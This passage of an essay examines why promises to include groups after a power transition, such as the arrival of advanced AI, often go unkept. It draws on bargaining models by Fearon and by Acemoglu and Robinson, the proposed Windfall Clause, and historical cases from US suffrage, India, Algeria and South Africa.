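Late changes do happen elsewhere, as they did with leaded petrol. Pierson describes how Britain's government brought about a switch to the metric system that might never have happened through the market. He considers this a modest case, because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everybody to switch at once. British road signs still give distances in miles. Pierson claims that path dependence narrows people's later choices without removing all of them.

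Public demand for AI rules could also grow. Carlsmith expects that political will might change dramatically as AI affects more people's lives, and Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse could offset public support for AI. Waiting could then make a strict law easier to pass but harder to enforce. If mass layoffs turned voters against AI in 2030, a new legislature could resist the companies' lobbyists, but it couldn't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded in 2028.

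## Why a promise to include people later may not be kept

A promise to include people later can fail because the person who made it no longer has much reason to keep it, even though they easily could. This is a more ordinary failure than a government finding that it can no longer keep a promise, for instance because a model it meant to control has already leaked.

### What a promise is worth

Suppose the leaders of a movement promise a group 30 of the 100 units they will control after a transition. Once the leaders are in power, the group can still strike or campaign against them, which would make them lose 10. Keeping the promise would mean giving up 30, so they will break it. They might give the group up to 10 to prevent the strike, so at most 10 of the promised 30 is believable.

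If the group can get 15 now, it should take the 15, even though that is only half of what the leaders promised. If it can get only 8 now, it does better to wait.

A court could make the full promise believable. If the court can impose a further cost of 25, breaking the promise costs the leaders 35, and they would rather hand over the 30. But they also have to expect the court to act. If *r* is the chance that the court rules against them and can enforce its ruling, they will keep the promise only when

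10 + 25*r* ≥ 30

so *r* has to be at least 80 percent. A court whose judges the new leaders can replace may not reach that.

A group that agrees to be included later can easily misjudge how much pressure it will be able to apply after the transition if the promise is broken. Dockworkers who can close a port today may agree to postpone talks about automation until the new cranes are running. By then a strike might delay only a few ships, and the owner, knowing this, would have less reason to keep the promise.

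### Bargaining when power is about to shift

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why countries with sensible leaders ever fight. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is some way of dividing them that both would prefer to war. One of his explanations is that the side that will be stronger later can't bind itself now to keep to such a division.

Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 a year. Each values a year's benefit a tenth less than the previous year's, so having all of it forever is worth 10. One country is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war would be 30 percent this year and 80 percent from next year on. Each country would lose 1 by fighting, and the winner would take everything.

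If the declining country fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 10, minus the 1 it would lose by fighting, which is 6. Both countries would do better if the rising one took 0.35 a year forever, because the declining country would then get 6.5, and the rising one would get 3.5 instead of the 2 it could expect from war. But next year the rising country could demand 0.9, and the declining country would have to accept, since fighting would gain it nothing more. Even if the rising country gave up its whole share this year, the declining country could expect only 1.9 in total, so it fights now.

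Fearon's general condition for this is

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising country's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining country's cost of war, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

This can happen even if neither country is greedy or dishonest. Fearon assumes that each understands the other's motives perfectly, and the distrust comes entirely from the situation. The declining country fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival.

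Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doubts that it caused the First World War by itself, because they initially hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

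A country about to develop superintelligence would be an extreme case of a rising power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to claim that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one country develops it. A patients' group or a union can't start a war, but it can refuse to cooperate while its cooperation still matters. Like a declining country, it may have good reason to cause trouble now over a deal that looks generous, because the promise may not be kept once it has less power.

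Fearon also writes that the rising side can make its promises easier to believe by giving away some of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, and sometimes did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would have a similar effect. A country that depended on its neighbour's chip factories would then have something to lose by breaking a promise to that neighbour.

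### Why elites gave up control of the vote

During the nineteenth century, wealthy elites in several Western countries let poorer men vote, although these men were likely to vote for higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a solution to a commitment problem. An elite facing unrest could have kept power and promised to spend more on the poor. But unrest dies down, and the poor had little reason to think the spending would continue afterwards. The vote gave them a way to secure it without relying on the elite's promise.

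Suppose the elite can transfer at most 10 a year to the poor, which would be worth 100 today if it continued forever. A revolution would destroy so much that it would be worth only 60 to the poor. The elite pays only in years when revolution threatens. If it threatens this year and in one out of five later years on average, the payments are worth 10 this year and 18 over all later years. The total of 28 is less than 60, so the poor revolt. If the poor have the vote, they don't revolt, because they can tax the elite every year and get the full 100.

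If the poor are better organised and can threaten revolution in seven years out of ten, the elite's payments are worth 73 to them, which is better than a revolution, so the elite can keep power. In this example, the elite has to share power only if the threat arises in fewer than about 56 percent of years. A group that can always cause trouble can believe the elite's promises, but a group with one brief opportunity should use it to get a share of control, because the promised benefits may stop once the opportunity has passed.

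Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal result behind this threshold in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), so the original statement should be read with some caution.

They use the threshold to explain why Germany's rulers built a welfare state without giving up control of the government, even though the country had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Germany became a democracy only in 1919, after military defeat had brought it close to revolution. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote earlier.

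Their most detailed evidence is from Britain. Riots broke out repeatedly in the two decades before the Reform Act of 1832, which mostly benefited the middle class. Parliament showed little interest in further reform during the calmer 1850s. An economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park came shortly before the act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Redistribution followed, with taxes rising from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927, although that period included a world war. The proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

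Neither Enlightenment ideas nor the desire to win elections seems to explain why elites extended the vote. The ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before Sweden and Germany became democracies. In Britain, the Conservatives passed the 1867 Reform Act and lost the next election. The act had enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest.

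The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, but France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. A share of control is easier to defend than a promise because people can use the control they have to protect their share, but they can still lose it.

### Was it really fear of revolution?

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Prime Minister Earl Grey as wanting reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the quotation against the parliamentary record and found that it joins statements from different occasions and gets some of the wording wrong. He also thinks that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the voting system, including universal suffrage. On this reading, Grey hoped that a small reform would satisfy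 people and make a big one unnecessary. This weakens the quotation as evidence that Grey backed reform for fear of an uprising, though the riots did happen.

Osborne reprints an article from the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a pro-reform newspaper, that describes the same bill from the workers' side. Supporters had told workers that the bill was a first instalment and that their turn would come later. In November 1831, the writer compared this to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each, pays the five strongest and most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five stood for the middle class, and the workers had just lost their most useful allies. Working-class men became the majority of voters in the towns only after the act of 1867, 36 years later.

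Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, tested the rival explanations on the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which approved the reform bill at its second reading by 302 to 301. They compared how members voted with events in their constituencies. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful public meetings mattered more than fear of revolution, and some members supported the bill because they or their constituencies stood to gain. By their estimates, the bill would have failed without these influences.

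Other studies give fear a larger role. Aidt and Franck mention their earlier study, in which constituencies near rural riots were more likely to elect reformers later in 1831. So the riots may have influenced the voters who replaced sitting members, even though they didn't influence the members themselves. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues conclude from evidence on Europe, Africa and Britain that credible threats of revolution systematically led to reform. The safest conclusion seems to be that pressure mattered and didn't have to be violent, which is encouraging for groups whose leverage consists of petitions and votes.

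The theory's most relevant claim here is that representation makes a promise credible. Dower, Finkel and colleagues tested this claim in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017). They studied Russia, where the tsar created elected local assemblies in 1864 and fixed the number of peasant seats in each district. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's surprising prediction that the best-organised groups get less representation, and contradicts many other theories.

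But the prediction about redistribution failed. Frequent unrest should have increased spending on peasants most in districts without assemblies, where it should have been their main way of making the state keep paying. Dower and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at the growth of rural schools: the link between unrest and new schools was more negative in districts without assemblies than in districts with them. They say that no existing theory explains both results. The Russian case suggests that a group asked to wait may not get what it was promised just because it has a reputation for making trouble.

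Elites may also share power without being threatened. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004), a majority of the elite votes for a wider franchise because it shifts politicians from handing out favours to providing programmes that benefit many people. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups this with other theories in which elites share power when they need outsiders to help pay for something valuable. A government that needs taxpayers, or a company that needs skilled staff, has this reason to include them, but the reason would be weaker after a transition in which AI did most of the work.

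### Agreeing before anyone has won

Before the transition, rivals may accept terms that the eventual winner would refuse afterward. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a country that cares most about getting the first few percent of everything prefers a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of getting it all.

A square-root function is a simple way to represent this preference. If a share *s* is worth √*s* to the country, then:

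Guaranteed fifth: √0.2 ≈ 0.447

One-in-five chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. The country would take any guaranteed share above 4 percent over the gamble, since √0.04 = 0.2. Its stronger rival, with an 80 percent chance of winning, would accept any guaranteed share above 64 percent, so both would gain from any agreement that gave the weaker country between 4 and 36 percent.

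The range shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

| Leader's chance of winning | Largest share the leader would give up | Smallest share the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 36 percent | 4 percent |
| 95 percent | 9.8 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 percent | 0.01 percent |

A leader that would have shared a third of everything while the race was still open will share a fiftieth when the race is nearly over, and nothing once it has won. This is the best argument for negotiating sharing terms early. But it assumes that the value a government places on its share grows with the square root of that share, so each additional gain matters less. A government that valued its last fifth as much as its first would be indifferent between a guaranteed share and a gamble on winning everything, and would have no reason to sign.

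Overconfidence could also prevent an agreement. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 percent, and the two demands will add up to more than 100 percent. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan before their war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. AI companies and governments that keep their progress secret may misjudge each other in the same way.

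Rivals might agree to share the gains because they don't know which of them will win, but the winner still has to keep that promise. Although two companies that each fear losing have a reason to insure each other, neither has the same reason to offer anything to people outside the race, such as nurses or farmers, who have no chance of winning and therefore nothing to trade.

### The Windfall Clause

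O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) tried to extend such promises to outsiders in *The Windfall Clause*. They proposed that an AI company commit in advance to donating a significant part of any profits so large that it could earn them only through an economically transformative breakthrough in AI.

A promise to share a windfall is cheap to make early because the windfall is unlikely. Suppose a company promises to give away half of any yearly profits above 1 percent of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. The company would owe nothing until its profits passed $1.2 trillion, and it would owe $1 trillion if they reached $3.2 trillion. If it puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, the promise has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, and the company may think goodwill among its staff and the public is worth that much.

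No AI company is publicly known to have adopted the clause. If one did, a court would have to enforce it as a contract. That might work well against a company of ordinary size. But a company that owed $1 trillion could spend a great deal to avoid paying, for example by moving profits into subsidiaries or lobbying to change the law, and still save money. The threat of a lawsuit would work only if the company expected to lose and losing would cost it more than the donation.

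Someone would also need the right to sue if the company broke its promise. A family in Malawi that stood to benefit would have no contract with the company to enforce. The company could appoint an independent trustee and give it shares immediately, so that the trustee had votes and an income before any windfall arrived. The shares would be harder to take back than a promise to pay, for the same reason that the vote was worth more than a promise of poor relief.

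Even a clause that worked perfectly would only share money. A company could donate half its profits and still decide by itself which systems to build, so the clause would be a poor substitute for giving people a real part in decisions.

### Promises people keep without being forced to

Many people keep promises they could break. A leader may keep one because they believe in the cause, need the group again, or are honest.

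In the first example, the group should wait if it thinks the leaders are honest enough. If *v* is the chance that they will pay the full 30 whatever happens, and the group gets at most 10 otherwise, waiting can be worth as much as

30*v* + 10(1 − *v*)

This exceeds the 15 available now when *v* is above 25 percent. So a group can have reason to wait even if it isn't sure of its leaders, as long as they promise much more than it can get today.

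It is hard to find out what *v* is. Fearon shows that the other side learns nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice if a bluffer would gain by making the same one. A step that does require sacrifice is better evidence. If the director of the hospital that uses AI to sort X-rays gives the patients' group a seat this year, when an outsider is most inconvenient, the group learns more about her than it would from speeches.

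Repeated dealings can also give leaders a reason to keep the promise. The leaders in the example save 30 by breaking it and lose 10, for a net gain of 20. Suppose that they also need the group's cooperation, which is worth 4 to them each year from next year on, and that the group would withdraw it forever if they broke the promise. If each year again counts a tenth less than the year before, the cooperation is worth 36 in total, so the leaders keep the promise. If they expect to need the group for only two more years, the cooperation is worth about 7, so they break it.

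Acemoglu and Robinson reach a similar conclusion in an appendix that allows for long memories. The elite can then keep power through promises in more cases, but promises still fail if the threat of revolution is rare enough. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat to stop cooperating can't prevent a shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out. A government whose promise to its opponents depends on repeated dealings has the same credibility problem if the transition would let it get rid of those opponents.

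Women's suffrage is the best historical example of shared values leading people in power to include others. British suffragettes broke windows and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution, and attribute the reform mostly to changing attitudes towards women. They add that giving women the vote had no major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor, so the rich had less reason to resist. By the same reasoning, a company that believes in openness may well keep a promise to publish its safety tests, but that belief is less likely to make it give its critics a vote on whether to release its most profitable model.

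## Groups that were asked to wait

In May 1865, a month after the main Confederate army surrendered, Wendell Phillips became president of the American Anti-Slavery Society and told its members that "this hour belongs to the negro". He hoped to demand votes for women one day too, but wanted to settle one question at a time. People who distrust requests to wait often cite what happened next. They also cite Black Americans in the First World War, reformers in colonial India, and women in the Algerian and South African liberation movements.

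The five questions from the hospital example apply here too: who asked for the delay, who waited, until when, what the askers promised, and what leverage the group kept.

### American women after the Civil War

Phillips wanted women to wait until Black men could vote, but some abolitionists disagreed from the start. The Liberator Files' *The Ballot* quotes Henry C. Wright, who argued that same month that excluding people from voting by sex was as unjust as excluding them by colour. He called for a new movement to demand an end to both exclusions while Americans were already rebuilding their governments.

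Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and long supported women's suffrage, gave the best reasons for letting Black men go first. In a speech of May 1868, printed in the Frederick Douglass Papers Project's *Equal Rights for All*, he called their claim "a matter of life or death". The Ku Klux Klan was hunting and killing Black people, whereas women who asked for the vote mostly faced ridicule. He also told the women in his audience that their husbands, brothers and fathers could vote on their behalf, while a Black wife had no husband who could. Douglass himself could vote in New York only because he owned $250 worth of land, a condition the state didn't impose on white men.

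He repeated the argument a year later, at a stormy meeting of the American Equal Rights Association, which campaigned for both causes. According to the Frederick Douglass Papers Project's *We Welcome the Fifteenth Amendment*, someone in the audience asked whether everything he had said about the violence wasn't also true of Black women. Douglass agreed, but said they suffered it because they were Black, not because they were women. His answer explains why he put race first, but not why a Black woman, who faced the same mobs, should have to rely on the men in her family to vote on her behalf.

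Susan B. Anthony and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who led the women's suffrage campaign, responded to being asked to wait by asking Black men to wait instead. Anthony said that if the whole people couldn't have the vote at once, the most intelligent should get it first, by which she meant women, with Black men last. Stanton wanted no more men to get the vote until enough women had it to outweigh the existing voters, and she spoke of Black and Chinese men with open contempt.

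Douglass proposed resolutions welcoming the Fifteenth Amendment, which would ban states from denying the vote because of race, and pledging to work even harder for a further amendment covering sex. The meeting didn't adopt them, but Douglass kept the pledge, and spent part of the last day of his life, in February 1895, at a women's rights meeting. He couldn't give women the vote himself. The Republican Party might have been able to, but its 1872 platform mentioned women's suffrage only in noncommittal terms.

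It was also unclear how long Phillips's "hour" would last. According to Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, an account sympathetic to Stanton and Anthony, their newspaper quoted him as planning one idea for each generation: Black suffrage, then temperance, then the eight-hour working day, then women's suffrage. The newspaper was hostile to Phillips and may have quoted him unfairly. It concluded that women would have to wait three generations, slightly longer than they actually did.

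#### Would a joint demand have sunk both?

The best evidence that it would have comes from the Senate. In December 1866, Senator Edgar Cowan moved to strike the word "male" from a bill on voting rights in the District of Columbia. *History of Woman Suffrage, Volume II*, which Stanton and Anthony edited with Matilda Joslyn Gage, records nine votes for his motion and 37 against. A constitutional amendment would have needed 31 of those 46 votes. Cowan opposed Black suffrage and may have wanted only to embarrass the bill's supporters, so the nine votes could overstate how many senators wanted women to vote.

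The evidence from the states is less clear. In 1867, Kansas voted on Black suffrage and women's suffrage as separate questions on the same day. Black suffrage got about 35 percent of the vote and women's suffrage about 31 percent. George Francis Train, a rich Democrat who campaigned for women's suffrage, attacked Black suffrage in his speeches, and Douglass accused him of using the women's cause to defeat it. But Black suffrage also lost where women's suffrage was not on the ballot, in Connecticut in 1865, in Ohio in 1867, and twice in Minnesota before it won there in 1868. Pairing the two in Kansas may therefore have done little to reduce support for Black suffrage.

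Douglass and Phillips were therefore right that adding women to the Fifteenth Amendment would probably have defeated it in Congress, whatever voters in Kansas thought. But leaving women out of the amendment did not rule out supporting a separate campaign for their suffrage, and Phillips is easier to criticise for withholding that support.

Wendell Phillips headed the Hovey Fund, a bequest that supported abolition, women's rights and other reforms. Under its terms, the remaining money would go to the other causes once slavery was abolished. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865, but Phillips decided that slavery wouldn't really be over until Black men could vote, and he kept spending much of the money on campaigning for their suffrage. He both controlled the money and judged whether the condition for redirecting it had been met.

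In *Free-for-all*, a review of Faye Dudden's history of the dispute, Silber (2011) defends Phillips. President Andrew Johnson had warned that emancipation was only an experiment, so Phillips had good reason to think the work was unfinished. Silber attributes the women's defeat mostly to the period's intense racial conflict, which convinced reformers that a campaign for women's votes would get in the way. She may well be right about the danger, but it would still have been fairer to let someone other than Phillips decide when the women's turn came.

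The women had little leverage. They couldn't vote against Republicans who ignored them, and the law generally gave a married woman's wages to her husband. They also depended on abolitionist newspapers for publicity. Stanton and Anthony looked for other allies and accepted Train's money, which alienated many of their old ones. In 1869 the movement split into two rival associations, which didn't merge until 1890.

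The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred denying the vote because of race, in February 1870. They didn't ratify the Nineteenth, which extended that protection to women, until August 1920. Lucy Stone had expected a much shorter wait. In an 1869 speech in the archive Speaking While Female, she welcomed the Fifteenth Amendment, though she thought women's votes would do more for the country. She predicted that women in some places would vote for president in 1872. Women first voted for president in Wyoming in 1892, after it became a state.

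Phillips was not to blame for the whole delay. The Senate first voted on a women's suffrage amendment in 1887, when women were no longer competing with anyone else's amendment, and still rejected it by 34 votes to 16.

Black men got the vote before women did, but this didn't secure their rights for long. Violence and legal obstacles soon stopped most Black Southerners from voting, and this lasted until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Black women in the South had waited through the Fifteenth and Nineteenth Amendments, and most of them still couldn't vote.

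### Black Americans in two world wars

In July 1918, W. E. B. Du Bois, himself a Black leader, urged Black Americans to "forget our special grievances" while the war lasted and to stand with their white fellow citizens. He made the appeal in "Close Ranks", an editorial in *The Crisis*, the magazine he edited for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). He asked the government for nothing in return.

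Some of Du Bois's readers were furious. The army was considering him for a post in military intelligence at the time, and critics accused him of writing the editorial to get it. The army soon dropped the idea, and historians still disagree about how much the possible post influenced him. He also had less freedom than an editor would in peacetime, because Congress had passed the Sedition Act in May 1918 and federal officials were pressing Black editors to tone down their criticism.

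About 380,000 Black men served in the army during the war. In 1919, white mobs attacked Black neighbourhoods in Chicago, Washington and many other places, and lynched more than 70 Black people, including veterans. Du Bois had already changed his tone in "Returning Soldiers", published that May, which listed what the country still did to Black people and announced that the soldiers would "return fighting". The House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill in 1922, but Southern senators blocked it. In his 1940 autobiography, *Dusk of Dawn*, Du Bois wrote that he had become less sure he had been right in 1918.

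President Wilson publicly condemned lynching on 26 July 1918, after Black leaders had pressed him to speak. He may have done so because he needed Black soldiers and workers, but he needed them much less after the armistice in November. Black leaders had to strike any bargain before then, and Du Bois hadn't said what he wanted in return for Black support.

A. Philip Randolph led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a union of Black railway workers. In 1941, American factories were hiring quickly to make weapons, but many refused to employ Black people except as cleaners or labourers. Randolph called for a march on Washington on 1 July and eventually spoke of bringing 100,000 people.

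President Roosevelt wanted the march stopped and met Randolph on 18 June. By Randolph's account, the president offered to telephone the heads of the factories, and Randolph replied that he wanted something more definite. A week later, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8802, which banned racial discrimination in defence industries and federal employment and set up the Fair Employment Practice Committee to look into complaints. Randolph called off the march only after Roosevelt had signed the order.

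Randolph didn't get everything he had asked for. The order left the armed forces segregated. The committee had few staff and little power to punish anyone, and Congress let it lapse in 1946. Black workers' share of jobs in war industries still rose from about 3 percent in 1942 to about 8 percent by the end of the war. Employers were desperate for workers by then, which explains part of the increase, but the economist William Collins concluded in a 2001 study that the committee had helped too. Randolph took up segregation in the armed forces again in 1948, when he threatened to lead a campaign of refusing the draft. That July, President Truman ordered equal treatment in the military.

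Du Bois's decision to wait in 1918 and Randolph's refusal to wait in 1941 are not a controlled comparison, because Randolph had several advantages. The United States wasn't yet at war when he threatened to march, so he was harder to portray as disloyal. Since 1918, many Black families had moved to Northern cities, where they could vote and where Roosevelt's party needed them. If Du Bois had threatened a march in July 1918, the government might have prosecuted him. He could still have asked for something specific, such as a federal law against lynching, without making a threat.

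### Political reform before social reform in India

The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, began by asking for a larger Indian role in the British colonial government. Other reformers wanted to end child marriage and to make it acceptable for Hindu widows to remarry. In 1887 they founded the National Social Conference, which met alongside the Congress each year.

Most Congress leaders wanted to keep such questions off their own agenda. Dadabhai Naoroji, its president in 1886, said it should stick to matters that concerned the whole nation. The Congress included Hindus, Muslims, Parsis and others, and he didn't think such a mixed body was competent to reform each community's customs. This was a reasonable worry for a new coalition that could easily have fallen apart.

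Some people argued for the reverse order, saying that Indians weren't fit to govern themselves until they had reformed their society. This view was convenient for colonial officials. W. C. Bonnerjee, the Congress president in 1892, said he had no patience with it and asked whether Indians were really unfit for political reform because their widows remained unmarried.

The British government had meanwhile gone ahead with one social reform, raising the age of consent for girls, including wives, from ten to twelve in 1891. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a nationalist editor in Poona, opposed the law, partly because foreign rulers were imposing it. When the Congress met in Poona in 1895, his supporters threatened to burn down its pavilion if the Social Conference used it, so the reformers met elsewhere. People who put politics first could say that a self-governing India would be free to reform itself,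 but nobody said when those reforms would happen.

B. R. Ambedkar reopened the argument in 1936. He was born into one of the castes that other Hindus treated as "untouchable", now usually called Dalits. A reform society in Lahore cancelled a lecture it had invited him to give after reading the text, so he published it himself as *Annihilation of Caste*. He thought the Social Conference had lost so easily because it dealt with the family customs of high-caste Hindus and left the caste system alone. He described how higher castes kept Dalits away from public wells, schools and streets, and asked whether people who did this were fit for political power.

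Ambedkar gave a similar reply to socialists who wanted an economic revolution before dealing with caste. He argued that a poor man won't join a revolution unless he knows that the others will treat him as an equal once it is over. This is the problem of the unbelievable promise as a potential recruit sees it.

Ambedkar also claimed that political revolutions had generally followed social and religious ones, as when Luther's Reformation prepared the way for political freedom in Europe. His examples were selective, and India soon became a counterexample when it gained independence in 1947 with the caste system largely intact.

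But Ambedkar didn't wait until after independence to press Dalits' claims. He had leverage because the British were drawing up a new system of representation and had to decide how Dalits would vote. In 1932 they offered Dalits separate electorates, in which only Dalits would choose certain members of the provincial legislatures. Mohandas Gandhi thought this would divide Hindus and went on a hunger strike against it. Under enormous pressure, Ambedkar gave up the separate electorates, but he got 148 reserved seats in return, roughly double the number the British had offered.

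In 1947 B. R. Ambedkar became chairman of the committee that drafted independent India's constitution. It took effect in January 1950, abolished untouchability and reserved seats in parliament for Dalits, at first for only ten years. Parliament has kept extending the reservation, so the guarantee has outlasted its original term, which is the opposite of what someone worried about broken promises would expect.

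Everyday behaviour changed much more slowly. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, about 27 percent of households admitted to practising untouchability in some form. Ambedkar might have said that this resulted from putting politics first. A supporter of the Congress could answer that an independent parliament could at least pass laws against untouchability.

Women waited a little longer for changes in family law. Ambedkar resigned from the cabinet in 1951, partly because parliament had stalled his bill to reform Hindu marriage and inheritance. Parliament passed most of the reforms in separate laws in 1955 and 1956. The family reforms that the Congress had put aside therefore came within ten years of independence, but about seventy years after the Congress first met.

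### Algerian women and "not now, later"

Cynthia Enloe gave the best-known account of this kind of request in *Bananas, Beaches and Bases* (1989). She writes that nationalist women who raise problems they have with men often hear "not now, later". This advice assumes that people can understand and solve the nation's most urgent problems without looking at power between women and men. Enloe thinks this assumption is usually false, since a movement has to decide who will lead, who will fight and who will cook.

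She also argues that waiting changes the movement. Each time women keep quiet for the sake of unity, men's control of the movement becomes a little more normal. By the time it wins, men hold the important posts and design the new state. Women can then lose out without anyone deliberately breaking a promise, because the people who now decide may never have heard women's claim, or may honestly think that victory has settled it.

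The Algerian war of independence (1954–1962) fits this account well. The National Liberation Front (FLN), which led the fight against French rule, had no women among its leaders. Its 1956 programme, the Soummam Platform, assigned women to provide moral support, pass on intelligence, and arrange food and shelter. *No Longer in A Future Heaven?* (Sajed, 2023) describes how Algerian women, like those in many other anticolonial movements, put off their demands because they expected national liberation to bring women's liberation too.

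The women did more than the platform suggests. The novelist Mouloud Feraoun recorded in his journal that they carried the wounded on their backs, buried the dead, collected money and stood guard. A few planted bombs in Algiers, and some of these women became famous across the Arab world. French soldiers arrested and tortured women who helped.

The FLN promised Algerian women little. When the French claimed that Algerian men oppressed their wives, the FLN's newspaper replied that Algerian women didn't need emancipation because taking part in the struggle had already freed them. By that reasoning, the new state would owe them nothing further after the war.

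The National Charter of 1976 recognised women's rights and listed obstacles they faced, but Sajed notes that it offered no structural way to remove them. In 1981 the government drafted a family law in secret. Women demonstrated against it in Algiers, with the war heroines Djamila Bouhired and Zohra Drif among the leaders. They had no party or court to turn to, so they appealed to what the state owed them as former fighters. The government postponed the draft.

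The Algerian government passed the Family Code anyway in June 1984. The law required a wife to obey her husband, allowed a man up to four wives, and required a woman to have a male guardian to conclude her marriage. In 2005 the government dropped the duty to obey and weakened the guardian's role without abolishing it.

Algerian women might have done better if they had pressed their claims during the war, but the FLN built a one-party state that gave most men little say either. By the early 1980s it also faced a growing Islamist movement that wanted a conservative family law. A written wartime promise might not have survived this pressure, though women in positions of power might have. This is the part of Enloe's argument that the Algerian case supports best.

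Some of the women also joined for reasons unrelated to a promise. Sajed summarises interviews by Cherifa Bouatta in which some veterans said they had wanted to escape oppressive families, and others had followed relatives into the FLN. Many remembered the war as a time when their male comrades respected them. Bouatta suspects that their disappointment after independence made those memories rosier.

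### South African women

The African National Congress (ANC) began in 1912 as a movement against white rule, but made women full members with a vote only in 1943. For decades it asked women to put national liberation first. *Family Feuds* (McClintock, 1993) quotes the ANC delegation to a 1985 women's conference in Nairobi as saying that adopting feminist ideas would be "suicidal" and that the movement couldn't exhaust its energies on women's issues.

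The ANC had changed its position by 2 May 1990, three months after the government lifted the ban on the organisation. Its executive declared that the experience of other societies had shown that women's emancipation was not "a by-product" of a struggle for democracy, national liberation or socialism. It said the ANC would have to deal with the issue directly, including within its own ranks.

McClintock welcomed the statement but doubted that it would change institutions. She pointed to trade unionists who had recently dismissed a call to deal with sexual harassment as "bourgeois imperialist feminism". She also argued that women who can't organise during a struggle won't be able to after it, and that no national or socialist revolution had ever brought about a full feminist one. Hardly any country would meet the standard of a full feminist revolution, with or without a liberation struggle.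 Her claim about organising is more useful because events over the next four years roughly tested it.

In July 1991 an ANC conference rejected a proposal to reserve 30 percent of the seats on its national executive for women. When talks on a new South African constitution opened that December, nearly all the delegates were men.

But women from rival parties had begun to organise together. In April 1992 they launched the Women's National Coalition, which included members of the ANC, the ruling National Party and the Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party, along with church and rural groups. They agreed on little except that women should take part in the talks and have equality in the constitution. By 1993, after protests, each party had to include a woman in its negotiating team.

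Those places mattered when traditional leaders asked to exempt customary law from the constitution's ban on discrimination. The exemption could have protected rules that kept women from inheriting or from having an equal say in their marriages. Rural women and their allies campaigned against it, and the negotiators refused it. The interim constitution, which took effect in April 1994, banned discrimination on grounds of sex and gender, and the final 1996 constitution kept the ban. In 2004 the Constitutional Court relied on that ban to strike down a rule that gave a dead man's property to his male relatives.

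The women's leverage came largely from timing. The old government and the ANC both needed an agreement the country would accept, and every party was about to face an election in which half the voters would be women. The ANC reserved 30 percent of the places on its candidate lists for women. Women's share of seats in parliament rose from under 3 percent to about a quarter.

Even so, constitutional equality did much less for a woman whose husband beat her than for one who wanted to challenge a law in court. Violence against women remained extremely common. The coalition that had won women a share of power also weakened after 1994, as many of its leaders moved into parliament and government. Shireen Hassim's history of the movement, *Women's Organizations and Democracy in South Africa* (2006), describes how hard it was to keep up pressure from outside the state after so many experienced activists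 had joined it.

### Comparing the cases

Black Americans appear twice in the table because Du Bois and Randolph made opposite choices:

| Who was to wait | Who asked | Until when | What the askers promised | Leverage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American women, 1865 | Abolitionists and Republicans | Black men had the vote | Some leaders' support for a later amendment | Very little | The Nineteenth Amendment in 1920 |
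| Black Americans, 1918 | Du Bois | The war was over | Nothing | Soldiers and workers, until the armistice | Riots, lynchings and no federal law |
| Black Americans, 1941 | Roosevelt, who wanted the march stopped | No clear date | Telephone calls to employers | A planned march, votes in the North | Executive Order 8802 within a week |
| Indian women and Dalits | Congress leaders | Self-government | No definite reform | For Dalits, talks about representation | Legal rights from 1950, slow social change |
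| Algerian women | The FLN | Independence | Almost nothing specific | The fame of some former fighters | The Family Code of 1984 |
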